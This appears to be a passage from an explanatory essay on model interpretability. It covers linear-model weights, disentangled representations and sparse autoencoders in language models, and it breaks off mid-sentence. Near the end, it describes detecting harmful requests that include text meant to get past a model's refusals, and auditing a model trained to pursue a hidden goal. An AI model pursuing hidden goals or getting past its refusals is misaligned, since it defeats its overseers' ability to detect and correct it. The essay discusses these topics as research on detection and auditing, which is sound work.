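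For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The weight on the total number of rooms may have been especially confusing because it was negative, to account for the correlation between rooms and bedrooms.

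Being able to guess the model's predictions didn't lead people to make better use of them. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it. Those who saw the two weights followed it no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller effect remains possible. Participants who saw the two weights reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

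The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced this apartment. People who could see the weights corrected the error less than people who couldn't, in both the first experiment and the repeat.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible weights did no harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, the weights did harm again, unless participants saw a message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

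The weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find an error. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The researchers knew what kind of fault to look for and had time to think about it, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a small fee. Neither group tells us much about doctors or loan officers, who know their subject well but may know little about regression.

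### How much the labels contribute

The participants could make sense of the apartment model partly because its inputs had names like "bathrooms". The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that people credit a model for understanding that comes from its labels. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if the diagram described how the season affects someone's sleep. Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means finding out what its variables correspond to in the world. Without the labels, this is no easier for a node in a diagram than for a neuron in a network.

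The argument extends to linear models, although Wentworth doesn't discuss them specifically. If we replaced the names of the apartment model's inputs with random strings, people could still calculate every prediction, but they wouldn't know what they were calculating. The model would be simulatable but not decomposable. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an explanation as evidence from a model plus the meaning a person gives it. On this view, a table of weights is evidence and becomes an explanation only when someone interprets it.

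But labels on measured inputs are more trustworthy than Wentworth suggests. When a linear model uses the number of bathrooms in an apartment, someone has counted them, and a sceptical reader can count them again. A neuron comes with no such record, so researchers have to discover what it represents. Even a correct label may not fully explain an input's weight, though. In the pneumonia data, "asthma" correctly named a diagnosis, but its weight also reflected the treatment those patients received.

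The number of parts also matters. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay points out that a model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though it hardly matters whether a model has a trillion or a quadrillion. This is a good defence of small linear models, because a person can investigate five inputs one by one even if none of them is labelled.

### Making linear models easier to read

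Defenders of linear models usually restrict them, for example by allowing only a few non-zero weights, and rarely recommend using thousands of correlated inputs. Bersimas and colleagues mention also restricting the weights to whole numbers, so that a user can add up points to get a score. This makes a model much easier to simulate and may reduce accuracy only slightly. Lin and colleagues note that when data are scarce, a rule that gives every input the same weight can predict better than one that estimates each weight separately, because the estimation errors may be larger than the true differences between the weights.

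A sparse model can still contain a suppressor. For example, one of the two inputs to the model x₁ − x₂ is a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that the most accurate sparse model may need one.

We could also fix the signs of the weights in advance. If we forbid negative weights in that example, the best model is ½x₁, which leaves out the irrelevant input. In the example of the children, the same rule removes body weight from the model, which makes the predictions less accurate. With duplicate inputs, it excludes 5x₁ − 3x₂ but still allows both 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂. A sign constraint therefore prevents some misreadings, but it can make predictions less accurate. It also requires knowing the right sign, which isn't always obvious, as the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example showed.

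Additive models, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, replace each straight line with a curve, so they can represent effects that no choice of weights can. In Salih and Wang's example, hotel bookings in a tourist city might rise with temperature up to a point and then fall. A linear model could give temperature a weight near zero even though bookings depend heavily on it, while a curve would show the rise and fall. But additive models have the same trouble as linear models with suppressors and correlated inputs. The model x₁ − x₂ is itself additive, with one rising line and one falling line, and its graphs would suggest that x₂ matters for s.

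We can also leave the model as it is and explain it in a better order. Bertsimas and colleagues propose introducing a linear model one change at a time and measuring the error after each step. In their example, the error is 2.04 before we use height or body weight. Adding 2.12 × height reduces it to 1.13, and then subtracting 0.94 × weight reduces it to 0.25. If we subtract the weight term first, the error rises to 4.74. Both orders end with the same model, but the first makes it clearer that body weight is a correction to height.

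### Who can read a linear model, and for what

A linear model is interpretable to someone who wants to recalculate an output or know how editing one recorded value would change it, if they are comfortable with the arithmetic and the model has few enough inputs to work through, each with a known meaning and unit. A rejected loan applicant could use the model to check the lender's calculation, or to see how many points a lower debt ratio would add to their score. But the weights would not show whether lowering the ratio makes anyone more likely to repay.

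A linear model's weights reliably show which inputs are related to the outcome only when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Each input's covariance with the outcome is then roughly its weight times its variance, so the weight and the covariance have the same sign. When the inputs are correlated, the reader also needs to know how they relate to one another. For example, a doctor who knows that blood pressure rises with age can make sense of a negative weight on age, but a patient who can do the same arithmetic without knowing this may think that the model associates old age with good health.

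## Whether disentangled representations help in use

A linear model is easiest to interpret when its inputs have known meanings and are nearly uncorrelated. A disentangled representation is supposed to provide such inputs, even from images. If it does, models trained on it should need fewer labelled examples and perform better on combinations and conditions missing from their training data. People should also find the representation easier to interpret. Each of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

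Most of the evidence on the first two comes from one kind of study. Researchers train many encoders, score how disentangled each one's code is, train a second model on each code for some task, and check whether high scores go with good performance. Such a correlation doesn't show that disentanglement caused the good performance, because the codes also differ in other ways. Suppose half the encoders produce z from the earlier example, which has an object's brightness and size as separate numbers. The other half produce a blurred version of u, in which both numbers mix brightness and size. Models that use z will do better at any task that requires knowing the brightness precisely, and z will have the higher disentanglement score, but the blurring could explain the whole difference in performance. To rule this out, we would have to compare z with an unblurred u.

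### Fewer labelled examples

In their 2019 study of more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled codes were useful. They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees to predict the true factors, such as an object's shape or size, from each code. Codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to allow more accurate predictions. To test whether predictors using these codes also needed fewer labels, they divided the accuracy reached with a small labelled set by the accuracy reached with a large one. They found no reliable relationship between this ratio and disentanglement. In the extended version of the study, they again could not confirm that disentangled codes reduce the number of examples a later model needs.

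This measure could miss a real benefit. If one code gives 60% accuracy with few labels and 80% with many, and another gives 72% and 96%, the ratio is 0.75 for both, yet anyone short of labels would prefer the second code. The benefit also depends on the later model. A logistic regression can do exactly as well with u as with z, because any weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ is also a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. A decision tree usually splits on one number at a time, so with u it needs many splits to approximate a threshold on brightness.

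*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reported a more favourable result on a harder task, modelled on the picture puzzles in IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and a network has to choose the missing picture from six candidates. Between one and three factors, such as object colour, stay constant along each row. The network has to identify these factors and find the candidate that keeps them constant in the last row.

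The researchers trained 360 encoders on single unlabeled pictures, using six variants of the VAE, six settings of each, five random seeds and two sets of images. They then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each encoder's code, or 3,600 in all. Early in training, networks with more disentangled codes solved more puzzles. The correlation was strongest for two scores that measure what happens to the code when one factor stays fixed and all the others vary. It was slightly weaker for DCI disentanglement and fairly weak for MIG. By the end of training, none of the scores correlated strongly with the number of puzzles solved, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted it better.

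Solving a puzzle is much harder than predicting brightness, with either code, because the network has to do more with the factors. It might need to check that three objects are equally bright although their sizes vary. With z, it can compare one number across the three pictures, but with u, both numbers change with size, so the network first has to learn that brightness is (u₁ + u₂)/√2. It has to learn something similar for every factor while also learning how the puzzles work. With enough training it can do this, which would explain why the advantage faded.

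The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps, which is early only relative to the full run. The networks saw 32 new puzzles at each step, so by then they had seen 640,000 of the eventual 3.2 million. We can infer little from this about whether disentangled representations would help a hospital with 200 labelled scans.

The researchers checked whether the entangled codes had simply lost information. Most of the encoders reconstructed their pictures well. Among the half of the puzzle-solving networks with the best final accuracy, disentanglement still correlated strongly with early performance, while lower reconstruction error brought little benefit. But reconstruction error is a crude measure of what a code contains, because getting the shape of a small object slightly wrong changes only a few pixels, even though the puzzle's answer may depend on that shape.

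In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024), Nai, Wen and colleagues found across several datasets, encoders and network designs that networks did not need a code with one factor per dimension. The amount of information a code carried about the factors predicted performance better than how disentangled it was. The more informative codes also tended to be more disentangled, which Nai and colleagues think explains the correlation earlier researchers had found between disentanglement and performance.

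Their explanation seems more likely than the original one, though it doesn't rule out a small head start from disentanglement. An engineer who only wants to choose a good encoder might not care about the cause, since a correlation is enough for that. But computing the scores requires knowing the true factors, and someone who has those and some labelled examples of the task could just test the encoders on the task.

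### New combinations of familiar factors

A network that has learned from red apples and green pears should ideally handle a green apple too. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). They left certain combinations of factors out of the training images, then tested whether VAEs could reconstruct images of those combinations. The VAEs succeeded only in the easier cases, no matter how disentangled their codes were. The result was the same when they bypassed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors, which are a perfectly disentangled code.

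The test with the true factors is especially useful because it doesn't rely on a correlation between scores and performance. It shows that a perfectly separated code is not enough if the decoder hasn't learned to draw the factors in combination. Recognising a green apple might still be easier than drawing one, since a classifier for "green" can ignore the shape.

For recognition, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that codes need a particular geometry. They consider a fixed encoder and train a linear classifier on its codes for each concept, such as colour. They require that classifiers trained on a suitable sample of the combinations get all the combinations right, and that retraining on another suitable sample leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For concepts with two possible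 values, they prove that the code of an image with concept values c₁, …, c_k must then be a sum:

code = v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + … + v_k(c_k)

The code is a sum of vectors, one for each concept, and each vector depends only on the value of its concept. Changing one concept must also move the code at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other. If this structure holds for ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes, the codes of all 1,000 combinations are sums of 30 vectors.

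A small example shows why the right angles matter. Suppose we train a classifier on the first three rows of this table to recognise green objects, then test it on the fourth. The codes are sums in both versions.

| Object | Code without right angles | Code with right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Small red | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Small green | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Large red | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Large green (new) | (0.4, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

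The usual training method approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In both versions, that boundary is where the first number equals 0.5. Without right angles, the large green object's first number is 0.4, so the classifier wrongly labels it as not green, whereas with right angles the number is 1 and the label is correct.

The theorem depends on strong conditions. One is that retraining leaves every probability exactly the same, which few users would insist on and which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. The geometry is also weaker than disentanglement, because the theorem requires each concept to have its own direction but not its own dimension. If we rotated every code in the right-hand column by 45°, the classifier would work just as well, but each number would then mix colour and size.

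Uselis and colleagues then examined existing encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from images with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. On a scale where 1 means that the codes are exact sums, the encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts were close to right angles. On a scale where 0 is a right angle, their average similarity was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. Cunningham points out that encoders like DINO learn features that look disentangled although nobody designed them to, while methods that try to recover the factors have not consistently produced useful codes.

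When classifiers were trained on 10% of the combinations, they were more accurate on new combinations if the encoder's codes were closer to sums. This is a correlation across encoders that differ in their training data and methods, and better training may explain both the sum-like codes and the more accurate classifiers. The combinations were also new only to the classifiers, since the encoders may have been trained on similar images.

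Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) compare codes more directly in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*. Their network divides its code into groups of units, and only the most active unit in each group switches on. They prove that if such a network perfectly solves enough different tasks that depend on the factors in a simple way, each group must represent one factor. The tasks supply indirect labels, so the theorem on unlabelled data doesn't rule out this result.

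In one experiment, Gutheil and colleagues used a fixed network to scramble each of the 5,400 possible combinations of five factors into 100 numbers. They then trained their network on 50 tasks with the scrambled numbers as input. It solved the tasks perfectly in four of five runs, and in those runs every group represented one factor. They then trained ordinary networks on a new task, some with the learned code as input and others with the scrambled numbers, and measured the AUC on combinations left out of the new task's training data.

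| Combinations in the test | Learned code, 100 examples | Scrambled numbers, 4,400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| Containing a pair of values never seen together | 0.987 | 0.917 |

The gap is impressive, but the learned code, unlike the scrambled numbers, came from training on 50 earlier tasks about the same factors. A fairer test would compare it with a code from a network trained on the same 50 tasks without the winner-take-all rule. That would show how much of the gap came from separating the factors and how much from the earlier training.

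Researchers can also look for a cause with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. *FlowComposer* (He, Li and Chen, 2026) reports an ablation of a system that recognises pairs such as "green apple" after training on other green things and other apples. The system extracts separate attribute and object features from each image. One network moves the attribute features towards the text description of the attribute, another does the same for the object, and a third computes how to combine the two movements.

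| Version | Unseen pairs, MIT-States | Unseen pairs, UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| Original system without these networks | 52.5% | 73.4% |
| One network for the whole pair | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Networks for attribute, object and whole pair | 48.7% | 60.6% |
| Networks for attribute and object, combined | 53.2% | 74.9% |

Replacing the separate attribute and object networks with one network for the whole pair clearly lowers performance, but the version with all three networks did almost as badly. The harm therefore seems to come from learning the pairs directly, which He and colleagues explain as overfitting to the pairs in the training data. All four versions start from the same separated features, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without them. The separation is also incomplete, because some object information leaks into the attribute features and vice versa. He and colleagues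 slightly improved their results by using this leaked information as extra training material.

### New conditions and correlated factors

A representation may also have to work when conditions change. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues studied this with simulated and real images of a robot in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021). More disentangled representations were associated with better performance when a model trained on them was tested under conditions missing from its own training data. This held when the encoder had already been trained on such conditions, but was much less clear when they were new to the encoder too. Images from a hospital's new scanner will usually be new to both the encoder and the later model.

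The case for disentanglement often relies on a 2019 study of fairness by Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. They showed that when a model predicts one factor from a code and a second, sensitive factor is unrecorded, the predictions can be unfair even if the two factors are independent. Suppose we want to predict brightness, and size is the sensitive factor. A model that relied only on u₁ would predict a higher brightness for larger objects, even though size and brightness are independent. In the study, several disentanglement scores correlated with fairer predictions across thousands of encoders.

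Outside artificial datasets, sensitive factors are rarely independent of other factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained the usual methods on images with correlated factors and found that the codes reflected the correlations. If bright objects are usually large, for example, the code may not separate brightness from size. A small number of labels, or weak supervision during training, could correct this. A lender whose applicants' incomes correlate with their sex therefore can't assume that an unsupervised method will put sex in its own dimension. To check, the lender would probably need to record the sex of at least some applicants.

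### Teaching robots from video

Robots need examples of actions to learn from, but most videos don't record movements in a form a robot can use. A latent action model is meant to infer the missing actions from the video. It compares two successive frames, produces a code for what changed, and uses the code to predict the second frame from the first. The code may mix the movements of the camera, the robot's arm and the objects the arm touches.

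*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into four groups and penalises overlap between them. The researchers tested whether changing one group affected the others. GDLAM scored 0.05 on their measure of leakage, and the best earlier model, MVP-LAM, scored 0.24. The earlier models have no groups, so the researchers split those models' codes in half for the comparison, which favours GDLAM.

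The more important test was whether robots learned better. Yang and colleagues trained robot controllers with each model's codes and kept the rest of the procedure the same. With GDLAM, the controllers succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER, 9.4 percentage points more than with MVP-LAM. On another set, LIBERO, they succeeded in 94.4%.

This is good evidence that GDLAM is useful as a whole. It is weaker evidence for disentanglement, because GDLAM's code also carried more information about the robot's actions than the other codes. The main ablations don't separate the effect of disentanglement from that of the extra information. When the groups had to share one bottleneck, for instance, the DCI score fell from 0.88 to 0.57, and the estimated information about actions fell from 1.22 to 1.10 bits. The much smaller drop in information suggests that the groups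 mostly reorganise what the code contains. But these ablations measure only the code, so they don't show whether the robots would have performed worse with a less disentangled version.

### Easier reading by people

None of these experiments tests whether people understand the codes. Ross, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). They asked people to reproduce a target, such as an image, by adjusting the dimensions of a model's code. Someone who can tell what each dimension does should be able to do this without much trial and error.

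On artificial data, where the true factors were known, people did better at the task with disentangled models than with entangled ones. The task also distinguished between them more reliably than other tests of human understanding did. On a real dataset, it distinguished between methods that researchers had believed, but had not shown, to differ in interpretability. Disentanglement scores could not have done this, because they require the true factors, which nobody knows for that dataset.

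This supports the claim about people more directly than a score does, but the models differed in more than their disentanglement. One model may have more dimensions to adjust than another, or change its output more smoothly, and either could affect how hard the task is. A code can also score highly and be hard for people to use. With the code that numbers ten floor colours in a scrambled order, someone would have to try one position after another to find yellow. Reproducing an image is also quite different from using a code to make a decision.

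Even when the separation works, people may need to understand the method to interpret its output. Slavutsky and colleagues trained DisCoVR on photographs of faces with and without glasses, so that the shared code would contain everything except the glasses. When they reconstructed faces from this code alone, every face had faint glasses, even if the person hadn't been wearing any. The code contained no information about glasses, so the network drew something in between. The researchers saw this as a sign of success, but someone who didn't know the method might reasonably conclude that the shared code stored information about glasses.

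Their results on immune cells are easier to interpret because the measured inputs are named genes. A biologist can look up the genes that the method linked to interferon, such as ISG15 and CXCL10, or measure them again in another experiment, without working out what any dimension of the code means.

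## Sparse autoencoders and the search for separate concepts in language models

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that have no predefined meanings. The passages that produce a large value at any one position in the list, called a unit, often have little in common. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated subjects, such as baseball, contract law and chemistry. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small additional network meant to rewrite the activations as a code in which each number stands for one concept.

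### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own unit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes this hypothesis as the main motivation for SAEs.

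For example, a model with two units could represent three concepts like this:

baseball = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), chemistry = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit changes for all three concepts, so it looks polysemantic. We can still identify a concept that occurs alone by multiplying the activations by each direction's coordinates and adding the products. A text about baseball scores 1 for baseball and −0.5 for the other two, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. But a text about both baseball and law has activations of (0.5, 0.87), and each of those concepts scores only 0.5. This method therefore works well only if few concepts occur together. A real model has thousands of units, so it can fit many more directions that barely interfere with one another.

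### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

An SAE tries to find these directions from the activations alone. For a list of activations x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder produces the code z, which has many more entries than x. Each entry is a latent, and the function σ sets small or negative values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activations by adding up one fixed direction for each active latent. Training minimises

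‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large number of activations. The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a price λ. Some versions charge for the number of active latents instead. Others, called TopK SAEs, simply keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 units per layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

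Like a β-VAE, an SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a penalty with an adjustable weight, and it needs no labels. But it adds no noise, and it expands its input instead of compressing it. Its decoder is also linear, so researchers can inspect a latent's direction or add it to the model's activations. Rotating the codes doesn't change the β-VAE's objective under its usual prior, but rotating the code (1, 0) by 45° raises the SAE's penalty from λ to 1.41λ. This penalty therefore favors sparse codes, which leads to the right concepts only if few concepts are active at once.

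*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without labels. A linear probe is a linear model trained on a network's activations to detect a property chosen in advance. After training an SAE, however, people have to work out what each latent detects, usually by having another language model read the passages that activate it most and write a short description.

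### Detecting harmful requests

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that relies on only a few latents should have little opportunity to pick up irrelevant cues, so it should keep working when the data change. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful user requests.

They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model, on harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests came with extra text meant to get past the model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for an innocent task, such as counting its words. The researchers used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 of the same kind for validation. Another 3,850 came from different collections, with innocent tasks and methods of getting past refusals that the training data didn't include.

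The baseline was a dense linear probe, which can use all of the activations. Its AUC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 under the new conditions. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe could fit the training data and did well on the validation data. Under the new conditions, however, it was distinctly worse than the dense probe, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected.

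The SAEs' training data did not include the model's own replies in conversations, so the researchers fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Dense probes trained on the original SAE's reconstruction x̂, instead of the original activations, performed 0.002 worse on familiar data and 0.048 worse under the new conditions. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the latter drop to 0.039. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that made little difference on familiar data but mattered more when the prompts changed.

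The dense probe was so accurate that the SAE probes could at best have tied with it, but Smith and colleagues would have considered even a near tie encouraging. They suggest several reasons why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with 20 latents. The SAE may also have missed some of the relevant directions. Or it may represent irrelevant cues just as well as relevant ones, so that limiting the number of latents doesn't exclude the irrelevant ones. The team later gave SAE research a lower priority.

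### Probes under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with baseline probes on 113 datasets. The tasks included telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page and whether one sentence follows from another. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks, all applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

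The researchers tested whether SAE probes would improve test results for an engineer who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAEs might have an advantage when an ordinary probe was hard to train. They reduced the number of training examples to as few as two, and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in either case. They also flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. Validation data would have been misleading in these last two tests, so they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression.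 The SAE probes had no advantage with flipped labels, and often did worse on the eight datasets.

One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent with the description "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the same examples. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A more accurate description would have specified English, but nobody looking only at English examples would have noticed the omission.

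The choice of baseline also mattered. When every probe could use only the last token (a word or part of a word), SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use each latent's largest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use the whole text.

Kantamneni and Engels also published a shorter account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A reader replied that even an ideal SAE might lose to logistic regression on this test, because the model might not represent the relevant concept at the layer the researchers chose, or the task might combine many basic concepts. Logistic regression could still combine hundreds of weak clues, while a probe on a few latents could not. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as descriptions of a model, but it doesn't help someone who needs a detector.

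### Steering

Researchers also use latents to change what a model writes, which they call steering. They add a latent's direction to the activations while the model is producing text, in the hope that the text will then involve the corresponding concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the descriptions of existing SAE latents. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

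3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

This score is close to zero if any of the three ratings is, so a method gets almost no credit for mentioning baseball in every sentence if it ignores the question. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. These are some of the average results.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
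| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. It takes almost no computation and beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved the SAEs' detection, but only to the level of a method that counts words. This improvement suggests that many of the automatic descriptions were poor, and Wu and colleagues partly blame them for the SAEs' results. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

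The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Suppressor variables may partly explain the poor steering, because the probe can give weight to units that only help it cancel noise, and changing those units needn't produce the concept. The difference in means avoids this problem because it is proportional to each unit's covariance with the label. For the same reason, Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to read a latent's meaning from the decoder's direction rather than the encoder's weights.

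Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench made SAEs look worse than they are. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select both the latents and the concepts, but the results show that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

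The same latent can also have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. A latent involved in copying, for instance, may raise the score of whichever word the model is about to copy, so no fixed set of words describes its effect. Latents related to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but even these usually varied in several ways. A latent can therefore have a clear description and affect the output without being a reliable way to control the model.

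### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe needs labelled examples, so nobody can train one for a concept they haven't thought of. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering such concepts, rather than for probing or steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. An auditor might find an unsuspected property that biases a model's outputs, or a medical researcher might find one that predicts patients' health. On this view, the failures of SAEs on known concepts are weak evidence about their value for discovery.

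While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The dense probe would presumably have learned them too, so SAEs deserve some credit for its success.

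Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human- and AI-written text. One latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe could have revealed this too. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

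One sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent responded to bad grammar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression could also reveal the labelling errors, but the single latent was more accurate on the examples that were mislabelled according to the vote. This makes sense because the SAE had learned the latent without seeing the labels, whereas the logistic regression had learned to reproduce them.

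Subhash and Josh say these faults were considerably easier to find with SAEs, because a public website already had descriptions of the latents. They also suspect that their logistic regression method would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important. A probe combines all its cues into one score, while an SAE separates them. Accuracy comparisons don't measure either advantage.

The argument for using SAEs for discovery also applies to auditing a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. Auditors who don't know the goal can't collect labelled examples of it, but they can look at which latents activate when the model behaves strangely. Smith and colleagues consider auditing a potential use for SAEs and are especially hopeful about using them to investigate unexplained failures. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work that used SAEs to find undesirable features in a preference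 model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Still, a successful audit with an SAE doesn't show that the auditors needed it, since they might have found the goal by questioning the model or searching its training data. A better test would compare two teams that have the same amount of time, with only one team using an SAE.

### Random directions as a baseline

Discovery also requires that the latents correspond to something in the model. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial activations whose underlying concepts they knew. They combined 3,200 concepts in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for one per concept. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the concepts.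 The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were common ones, which is a concern for auditors because a hidden goal may rarely be active.

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and kept part of each one random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. This version matched a fully trained SAE, at 0.70, on a test of how well single latents detect concepts such as a text's language. In another version, the directions could move up to about 37° from where they started. Its latents were nearly as easy to describe as a fully trained SAE's. Given a latent's description, a language model could tell whether a passage activates it 88% of the time, against 90% for the fully trained SAE. This version also did at least as well as the fully trained SAE at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

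A movement of 37° is small in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, but it still lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. The version with completely random directions did clearly worse at editing facts, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 compared with about 0.73. The results show that a clear description is weak evidence that a latent matches a concept the model uses, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will respond to recognisable kinds of text by chance. They don't show that training is pointless, and Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

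### Whether a second run finds the same dictionary

If two SAEs trained on the same activations find different concepts, it is hard to treat either set as the model's own concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this problem to the one Locatello and others had found with disentangled representations. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would produce nearly the same directions and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

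Finding the same directions is not enough. Suppose both runs learn these four:

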